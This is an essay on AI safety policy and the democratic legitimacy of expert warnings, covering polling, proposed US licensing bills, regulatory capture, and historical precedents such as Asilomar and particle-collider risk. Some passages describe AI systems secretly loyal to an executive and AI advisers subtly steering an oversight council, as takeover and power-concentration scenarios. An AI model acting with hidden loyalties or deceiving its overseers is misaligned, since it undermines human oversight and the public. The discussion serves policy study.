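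Governments have to weigh lives against costs, however, as they already do when they decide how much to spend on crash barriers. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. Requiring companies to protect their models from theft is probably one, since stolen models can also help ordinary criminals. But the reader who wrote that uncertainty cuts both ways asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Protection from theft would do little if a model's own developers could not control it.

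### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and they did before the warnings of autumn 2026. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) found that 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63 per cent in February 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) put it at 64 per cent in late September, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation happened between those two polls. The pollsters offered slightly different answer options, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed, but the majority view evidently did not depend on safety researchers' warnings.

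Americans who think AI is developing too fast may have reasons other than extinction risk. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers.

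Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents. These answers also don't show how likely people think extinction is, since someone could be somewhat concerned about a danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

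Stopping AI has much less support than slowing it. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Yet in a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. The institute campaigns for restrictions, but the format of the questions may explain much of the gap. Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose one option, while the institute's could support both a pause and slow, regulated development. Many must have supported both, since nearly three-quarters supported the latter.

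Independent safety standards are even more popular. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent of respondents would require companies to meet them even if this slowed development. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered, though the institute is an advocacy group and chose the alternatives.

People agree much less about who should be in charge. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate. According to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67 per cent had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI, and 59 per cent had little or none that companies would develop it responsibly. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI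 better, 39 per cent trusted neither.

The Future of Life Institute's respondents preferred international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies in fourth place. So a good part of the public might be happy to give scientists some power over AI. Estlund would not object if voters did this through their representatives, because the scientists could then answer "what makes you boss?" But a poll does not give scientists that authority, and a scientific organisation is different from a company's safety team, such as Anthropic's.

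### Agreeing on the danger and not on the remedy

*Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort, and Hinton and 400 scientists wanted a global body to contain AI. Voters are divided on this approach. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51 per cent favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent favoured acting independently. About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while about six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

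The legislator's response to such a disagreement should depend on its cause. A voter who prefers independent action may not have considered that a national ban could move the dangerous work abroad. If so, better information might change his mind. Or he may have considered it and concluded that China would cheat on any agreement, a subject that arms control specialists know more about than safety researchers do. He may also agree with everything the experts say and still accept a somewhat greater risk to keep foreign inspectors out of American data centres, in which case he has made no factual mistake for them to correct.

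Polls are a poor guide to how much people would sacrifice. In an effective altruism forum discussion of *Technocracy vs populism* (freedomandutility, 2021), a commenter cited a Reuters poll in which nearly 70 per cent of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change, but only a third were willing to pay an extra $100 a year in tax towards it. Quinnipiac warned its respondents that safety standards might slow AI development, but not that they themselves might pay more for anything or wait longer for a medicine. The 86 per cent might shrink considerably if people had to pay more or wait longer.

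In that post, freedomandutility suggests following public opinion more closely when uncertainty is high, because more moral views then count, and following experts more closely when the options differ greatly in how much good they would do. Extinction risk has both features, so the two rules conflict. To resolve this, freedomandutility proposes that experts try to persuade the public rather than policymakers. This takes longer, which is a serious drawback if Hubinger is right about the next decade. But a law that most voters understand and support is more likely to survive the next election, and slowing AI for a few months would do little good if the next government let the race resume.

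All these polls asked Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the people extinction would kill. A majority that voted to let American companies carry on would be accepting the risk for everyone in Kenya and Indonesia too. Estlund's question applies to that majority as much as to the researchers. This gives the legislator good reason to take international agreement more seriously than a 51 to 49 split among American voters would suggest, even though no existing body can speak for all eight billion people.

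## Does deference to safety experts concentrate power?

Safety researchers could still gain a good deal of power even if legislators keep their votes and nobody gives researchers the right to make law. A legislator who can't judge the evidence herself depends on the people who choose what to show her, draft the bill she votes on and later run the agency it creates. Even if they are all honest and right about the danger, they may settle most of the policy before she has a real say in it.

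### Whose idea of catastrophe?

In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp trace the study of existential risk to moral beliefs that they think few people hold. They call these beliefs the techno-utopian approach, which combines three views. Transhumanism is the hope that technology will produce beings with longer and richer lives than ours. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should aim for as much well-being in the universe as possible, no matter who enjoys it. Strong longtermism is the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future.

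These beliefs shaped the field's central definition. Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential, and he measures that potential largely by technology. By this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and equally for a billion years without major new inventions, just as it would be if they went extinct in a nuclear war.

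Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this odd, but they have little direct evidence. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of them men. Neither survey covered the general public. They also accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but object that relying on a single such view to decide everyone's future is risky.

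This criticism has less force against warnings of literal extinction, which Cremer and Kemp assume most people want to avoid. A researcher who fears that everyone will die within ten years doesn't need a theory about posthumans. But how much people should sacrifice for safety depends heavily on moral assumptions, especially about whether people who might never be born count. Cremer and Kemp say someone following the techno-utopian approach could recommend sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's distant prospects. They think ordinary citizens would almost never agree to this, which is one reason they want citizens' assemblies to approve the field's recommendations.

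Cremer and Kemp also worry about what frightened governments do. In 2019 Bostrom considered how the world might survive an invention that let almost anyone destroy civilisation. One possibility was for everybody to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by "freedom officers" who could send drones or police. Some readers take this as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp reply that it appeared in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and that Bostrom also promoted the idea in a TED talk.

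Cremer and Kemp call the habit of meeting a threat with emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later built much of its surveillance network on that law. In response to the threat of nuclear war, it gave the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. However, governments that are already coping badly may be more likely to use emergency powers, so the powers may not have caused the deaths.

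In 2021 Cremer and Kemp objected that the field preferred research on safe AI to delaying or stopping AI. That objection fits the field less well now, because by 2026 many safety researchers were asking governments to slow AI down. Cremer and Kemp prefer bans and moratoriums to surveillance, so a legislator who accepts their argument could still vote for a very strict AI law. They oppose a small group of like-minded experts influencing powerful people directly, without wider approval.

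### Power without bad motives

Richard Ngo, who defended Yudkowsky's worldview against Garfinkel, made a related criticism from inside the field. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power", whatever its motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, favour people who share their concerns when hiring and awarding grants, and try to prevent the release of some research and models.

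Any campaign seeks power to some extent, but Ngo thought the AI safety movement did so more than most. Its members tend to judge actions by their results, which power helps them achieve. Many also believe that time is short and that the rest of the world will act too late. They have also focused on a narrow elite with similar motives, partly because the movement is young and the danger is abstract.

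Ngo expected this to provoke a backlash even where the arguments were good. Outsiders can't easily tell why someone wants power, so they look at who would gain from a proposal. He cited attacks on billionaire donors and on companies that kept their models private, and the rise of a movement for fast, open-source AI. He suggested more work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much control over AI. He also thought it was more important for decision-makers to be competent enough to respond sensibly in a crisis than to be worried about AI already. He later added that people should stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" that AI goes well, because anyone who thinks so will be tempted to control everybody else.

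Several readers objected that there is no single AI safety community. Yoshua Bengio has little to do with Berkeley's non-profits, some of which are on bad terms with one another. Ngo answered that Baptists and Episcopalians also feel very different from each other but look much the same to an atheist. This is a good answer about what the groups want but a weaker one about power, because rivals who can obstruct one another have less power than a united movement of the same size.

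Other readers pointed out that Ngo worked at OpenAI, which was trying to build the most powerful technology in history and might benefit from a weaker safety movement. He added a note disclosing his job. His employer is a reason for some caution, but he had also written that AI companies are strongly power-seeking themselves.

The best objection was that asking a government to restrict AI is different from seizing control of AI. If researchers persuade Congress to pass a law, most of the new power goes to the government. Ngo replied that most proposals for safety regulation would still have people from AI safety decide which models to allow. Whether that is true depends on what the proposals say.

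The backlash did come, mainly against company leaders. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that Washington was losing patience with them and that they were becoming a "monumental political liability". A later reviewer of Ngo's post doubted that a more cooperative approach could have prevented the backlash, because Americans now divide politically over almost any issue that becomes prominent.

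### Writing the first draft

Experts can gain power long before a regulator exists, by deciding which problem a law addresses and whom it covers. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for legislation that, according to Quartz (2026), named four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that accelerates AI development. A legislator who starts from this list will probably focus on those four and may never ask whether the same bill should cover discrimination or unemployment.

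Technical definitions can matter just as much. Anthropic's framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. In October, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI, attacked an "Anthropic-written" bill circulating in Congress that had the same computing threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his complaint that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

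Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years, and many small firms could afford it. A bill that kept the conditions about revenue and spending would still exempt those firms, so the effect on competition could depend on a single clause that few voters will read.

Independent safety researchers also influence drafts. In December 2026 a California senator introduced a bill that would limit the share of computing power the largest AI developers may use for research and development, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, recommend the bill and disclose that they advised one of the organisations sponsoring it. They write for the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI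 2027* scenario. California's legislature can amend or reject the bill, but legislators will find it difficult to write a better version unless they can consult someone else who understands how AI companies use computing power.

### Deciding what others may know

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency then called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. According to the New York Times, the agency also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate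 threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Secrecy is well justified here, because publishing a method of breaking codes would help criminals. But outsiders can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat, or compare it with the agency's call for immediate action. Both could be right, because replacing a standard takes years and has to begin early. The National Security Agency is not a neutral judge either, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

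The companies have most of the discretion in this case. Independent cryptographers have no obvious way to make them disclose more, though the agency can press them to disclose less. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, secrecy gives people time to repair the standards but is no longer justified once the repairs are complete.

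Safety researchers who learn how to make a model help with a biological weapon must decide whether to publish what they found. A government could let a few cleared specialists from outside the company see such findings and decide when to release them. The public would still depend on experts, but the company that made the discovery would not make the final decision.

### Approving models

Licensing would give experts their most visible power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that American law require risk assessments, outside tests and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It should also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the development of the most capable AI. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

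The proposed speed limit includes a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block the training or release of a model.

Three serious proposals were before Congress by early December. The table compares them with Amodei's outline and the voluntary agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September.

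| Arrangement | Who examines the models | Who can stop one |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Outside auditors whom the companies hire | The company itself |
| Amodei's outline | Independent auditors, and evaluators inside the companies | The government |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator, by refusing to approve release |
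| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

None of these arrangements would let a safety researcher ban a model on their own authority. All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president. Courts can normally review an agency's decisions, and Congress can rewrite the law. If we consider only formal powers, Ngo's worry looks exaggerated.

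In practice, the people who run the tests would have more power than the table suggests. Suppose evaluators tell the Commerce Secretary that a model is dangerous. She will be blamed if she allows its release and it causes a disaster, but if she delays a harmless model, its customers will never know exactly what they missed. She therefore has a strong reason to follow the evaluators even when their evidence is poor, so they would in effect make many of her decisions. Their choice of test could also change the outcome, since a model might pass one reasonable test of deception and fail another.

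A law can also reduce the discretion officials already have. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff's licensing bill, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If a company needs an official's informal approval and is refused, it may have no published standard to cite. With a statute, it could at least argue that the official had broken the rules.

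Some proposals err in the other direction by giving experts duties without power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed centre would have almost no effect on releases.

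### Staffing the regulator

Few people know how to test the most capable models, and most of them have worked for AI companies or for organisations with close ties to the safety movement, as Paul Christiano had before he joined the government. If every regulator and auditor comes from this small group, its assumptions could become official policy without anyone voting for them.

The White House accord will test whether there are enough evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not be paid by the company, although some might hope to work there later. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests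 that the government could run the assessments itself while there are only about five frontier companies. It thinks this could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing.

Anthropic has already let evaluators into the company, and Amodei describes their access as similar to an employee's. This access could produce much better evidence than a test from outside. But Anthropic made the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it, so the evaluators cannot force the company to show them something it would rather hide.

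A regulator could depend less on one circle of experts by barring staff from assessing their former employers and by hiring inspectors from aviation or nuclear power. These inspectors would need time to learn about AI, but they already know how companies hide problems. Ngo's advice about competence is useful here because an agency that hired only people with a high p(doom) would be easy to attack as a front for the safety movement and might miss mistakes that a sceptic would catch.

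### Acting in an emergency

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous AI almost as soon as it became law, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues object that this is a very long wait given the speed of AI progress. The delay may also leave a gap in accountability, because if the government's safety standards are among the delayed measures, the secretary could spend those 18 months halting models without any detailed standard to apply.

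Cremer and Kemp fear this kind of power, but it is much narrower than Bostrom's surveillance system. A halting order would bind an AI company and would not require anyone to wear a camera. Still, a secretary who stopped a widely used model would affect millions of customers, and would probably base the decision on evidence they could not see. Congress could require each order to expire after, say, 30 days unless a court or a congressional committee extended it. It could also require the secretary to publish the reasons for each order, except details that would help an attacker.

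### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks thinks the whole approach is wrong. In September he told CBS News that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). When Amodei published his November proposals, Sacks called them "regulatory capture".

The simplest way safety rules could favour the largest companies is through fixed costs. Suppose audits and reporting cost each company $20 million a year. Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was about $65 billion in September, would spend about 0.03 per cent of its revenue on them, while a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 40 per cent. Anthropic could support such a rule out of sincere concern and still gain from it.

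Amodei's speed limit fits the theory less well. The leading companies have the most capable models to use in research, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back most. It might help them if it reduced the pressure to spend on a race, but it would not keep small rivals out if it applied only to the largest developers. Sacks also has interests, since technology investors often profit from start-ups that might have to pay for compliance, but neither man's interests make him wrong.

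Critics on the left share the suspicion but draw a different conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. If a company has drafted a bad rule, a legislature can write a better one, though that is harder than voting no. Lobbyists' support for a law does not show that the country would be better off without one.

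Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks favours product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, over a system of approvals. This would spread power more widely, because many judges and juries would decide cases and appeal courts could correct them. It might also work well for moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records. But no court can award damages after human extinction, and a company has no more to lose in a catastrophe that kills a million people than in one that just bankrupts it. Liability can therefore be only part of the answer to the largest risks. The SAFE AI Act combines it with government evaluation.

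State laws could provide another defence against capture. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could still impose stricter rules if companies captured the federal regulator, although companies would have to comply with several sets of requirements.

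### Who has the power otherwise?

If a legislator votes against every AI safety bill because she distrusts safety researchers, a few company executives will still decide what to train, when to release it and how much risk to accept. The public didn't elect these executives and can't vote them out. Their companies also employ many of the safety researchers, so refusing to create an outside authority would leave much of the expertise, as well as the power, with the companies.

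One example is the White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits and board reviews may well make the companies more careful, but a company that hires its own auditor and answers to its own board keeps the power to ignore unwelcome findings.

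Company leaders admit that this is dangerous. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He pointed out that the companies control large data centres, know best how to use the most capable models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by December the leaders of several companies were asking for outside limits on the same day.

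Many people who worry about extinction also worry about the concentration of power. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, puts AI takeover first on its list of the world's problems. Its *Extreme power concentration* ranks the capture of power by a few people among the most pressing. Some of the safety researchers FAR AI interviewed had a related fear of extreme inequality.

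The argument starts from the fact that powerful people have always needed help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A president who wants to stage a coup needs soldiers, and they may refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could do without most of that cooperation. An official might have military AI trained to obey him instead of the law. A company might secretly make its AI systems loyal to its chief executive, and they would seem to behave normally until they were needed.

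Money could have a similar effect. Governments have practical as well as moral reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people work harder and pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, the government would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted. Citizens who depended on the same companies' AI for news and advice might not notice the change, and if machines did all the work, they couldn't put pressure on the government by going on strike.

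80,000 Hours admits that much of the argument that AI could concentrate power is speculative. Like the argument for extinction risk, it depends on AI becoming far more capable than it is now, so someone who rejects that assumption can discount both dangers. But someone who takes extinction seriously because they expect such capable AI can't consistently ignore the concentration of power.

The field has done less about this danger than its ranking would suggest. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on it. As of September 2025, it had found one public grant programme for such work, worth $4 million, which is tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's other AI grants. Safety researchers may well be sincere about concentrated power, but they have relatively little tested advice to offer on it.

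The two dangers sometimes call for opposite policies. If only one organisation could build advanced AI, it might take more care because it would have no rivals to race against, but it would also have enormous power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours adds that competing to become that organisation could make people reckless. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), Ngo warned that safety policies that centralised control over AI might make an AI takeover easier, since a hostile system would have fewer places to seize.

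An imaginary scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how an oversight body could make things worse. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, automates AI research. The government, afraid of China, puts the whole industry under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. Within a few years, the AI advisers write most of the proposals and subtly favour Apex. Nobody else has models good enough to detect this, so the council, despite looking like a strong regulator, cannot check anything without asking the company it is supposed to restrain.

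Some measures would help with both dangers. An audit for hidden goals could find either an AI's own plan or an executive's secret instructions. Whistleblower protections would make it harder for a company or an agency to suppress a warning. If evaluators sent their reports to Congress as well as to the Commerce Secretary, neither the company nor the administration could suppress them on its own.

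80,000 Hours warns that closer government control of companies may also make it easier for officials to seize power. A president could press the Commerce Secretary to block a critic's model and approve a supporter's. Safety researchers in the agency might be unable to stop this, and the secretary could use their reports as an excuse. But if the law required the same tests for both models, a judge who could read the reports under seal could ask why the secretary had treated them differently.

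## How can expert warnings be checked in public?

A judge who reads evaluators' reports under seal can check what a regulator did with them, but most people will never see those reports. The public can judge a warning only if ordinary citizens, or people they have reason to trust, can question the experts who give it. Scientists have been questioned this way before about disasters that had never happened, in debates over genetic engineering and particle colliders.

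### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. This technique, called recombinant DNA, worried some of them. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a 1971 phone call from Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who planned to add bacterial genes to a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack feared that the hybrid might get into bacteria that live in the human gut.

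In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The technique used in them had harmed nobody, but scientists seem to have complied (Sundaram, 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that most of it could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health, which funds most American biomedical research, based its 1976 guidelines largely on their conclusions.

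The biologists were quite good at finding gaps in one another's knowledge. When one group proposed detailed safety rules, Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics in Britain, asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted that they had too little experience. An outsider could have asked the same question, but few were present. Sundaram counts a handful of lawyers and a single bioethicist. Berg had the final say over the invitations, and the 16 journalists had to promise to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

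On the third day, participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Biological warfare and gene therapy were also left off the agenda, and the historian Charles Weiner complained that participants had treated the whole matter as a technical problem with a technical solution.

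Nearly everyone who set the rules at Asilomar wanted to do the research, which gave them a reason to keep the rules lax. But the biologists had already delayed their own work, and they may even have been too cautious. Two years later, scientists at another meeting dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* could become a dangerous germ. Self-interest seems to have affected which questions the people at Asilomar discussed more than how they answered the technical ones.

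### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. After a local newspaper put the plan on its cover, Cambridge mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had often fought with Harvard, called public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels. The council also created a board to study the danger, and later extended the moratorium by three months.

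The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board's members. He told the council that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because disagreement among scientists had caused the problem and he doubted that he could find any who knew the subject well and had no "preconceived views" about it.

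Sullivan appointed nine residents instead. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a member of a neighbourhood committee, a former councillor, Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who ran a business, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University. None of them did biological research. The health commissioner gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest, and Hayes took over as chairman.

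Cramer reported that the board had two months, but it took more than four. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The witnesses included senior officials, laboratory technicians and critics of the research. Scheffler (2025) writes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the board acted as a "citizens' court" and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

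The board unanimously recommended allowing research at the P3 level, but with conditions beyond those of the NIH. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which passed by nine votes to none, made these conditions law. Scientists working at P3 had to use weakened bacteria that would rarely survive outside a laboratory. Universities had to test whether the organisms they created resisted common antibiotics, and try to detect any that had survived in their workers' intestines. A new city committee could inspect laboratories, and anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day. The city banned experiments more dangerous than those at P3.

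The Crimson calls these rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in Science for the People's magazine, calls them significantly stricter. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the city forbade work that he wanted to do and the NIH allowed. But Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, found that the board had impressed prominent biologists on both sides. George Wald, who opposed the research, praised its "sober judgement", and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, had only one reservation.

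The board could find out how much evidence supported the scientists' reassurances, even though it couldn't determine for itself whether the altered bacteria were dangerous. In comments printed with Park and Thacher's article, Krimsky wrote that many claims of safety rested on analogies, deductions from evolutionary theory and extrapolation from very little data. Some of the board's conditions, such as monitoring workers, would produce the missing evidence while the research continued. This is a useful model for AI, because a board of non-experts who could not calculate the chance of extinction could still ask which parts of the argument anyone had tested and make further tests a condition of going ahead.

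Sullivan's method had weaknesses. He chose every member of the board, and a less careful official could have chosen allies. Park and Thacher admit that cities can't count on officials choosing so well. The board was also not entirely free of commitments, since Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People. And it depended on local scientists who were willing to contradict Harvard and MIT in public. Critics of AI companies are easy to find, but those who have seen unreleased models usually work for the companies or have signed confidentiality agreements.

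A city's rules also apply only within its borders. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes the councillor Barbara Ackermann, who thought a ban would be futile because scientists would just "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Opponents of national limits on AI make the same argument about China.

Cambridge's rules did not drive the new biotechnology industry away. When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, an executive preferred Cambridge because the battle there "has been fought", while the surrounding towns were still unpredictable. Biogen also helped revive the city's ordinance after the council repealed it by accident. The rules were not the only attraction, since Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, but Biogen's choice is evidence that public scrutiny does not have to ruin a technology.

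### When the expert argument is wrong

Particle colliders smash tiny pieces of matter together at almost the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The main reply was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

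A team led by the physicist Wit Busza estimated that, under one set of assumptions, the chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about how courts could deal with such risks, the team said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After another physicist, Adrian Kent, pointed out problems in the analysis, the team changed the limit to 1 in 50,000, thanked him, and stopped trying to say what level of risk was acceptable. Outside criticism worked well here, because Kent corrected a matter of fact and the physicists stopped answering a question about values that their expertise did not cover.

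Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drew a more general lesson. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford. They pointed out that when a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, it really gives the chance of disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then:

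P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is one in ten thousand if the argument is flawed. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million. The total risk is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

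The chance that an expert's argument contains an error may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. One safety argument for the New York particle collider had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, or three in a thousand.

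In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to discuss the matter would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this and found that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the original conclusion was still right.

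A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN made three arguments about black holes, each intended to hold if the previous one failed. Ord and colleagues also recommend appointing one team to assess a risk as objectively as possible and another to argue that the danger is real, then letting the teams criticise each other.

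The formula applies to alarming estimates as well as reassuring ones. The table applies it to three estimates of AI risk from earlier in this debate. It assumes an invented 10 per cent chance that the argument for each estimate is flawed, and a 5 per cent risk if it is.

| Stated risk | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 0.12% (the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate) | 0.6% |
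| 10% (close to Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent") | 9.5% |
| 99.99% (Yampolskiy) | 90.5% |

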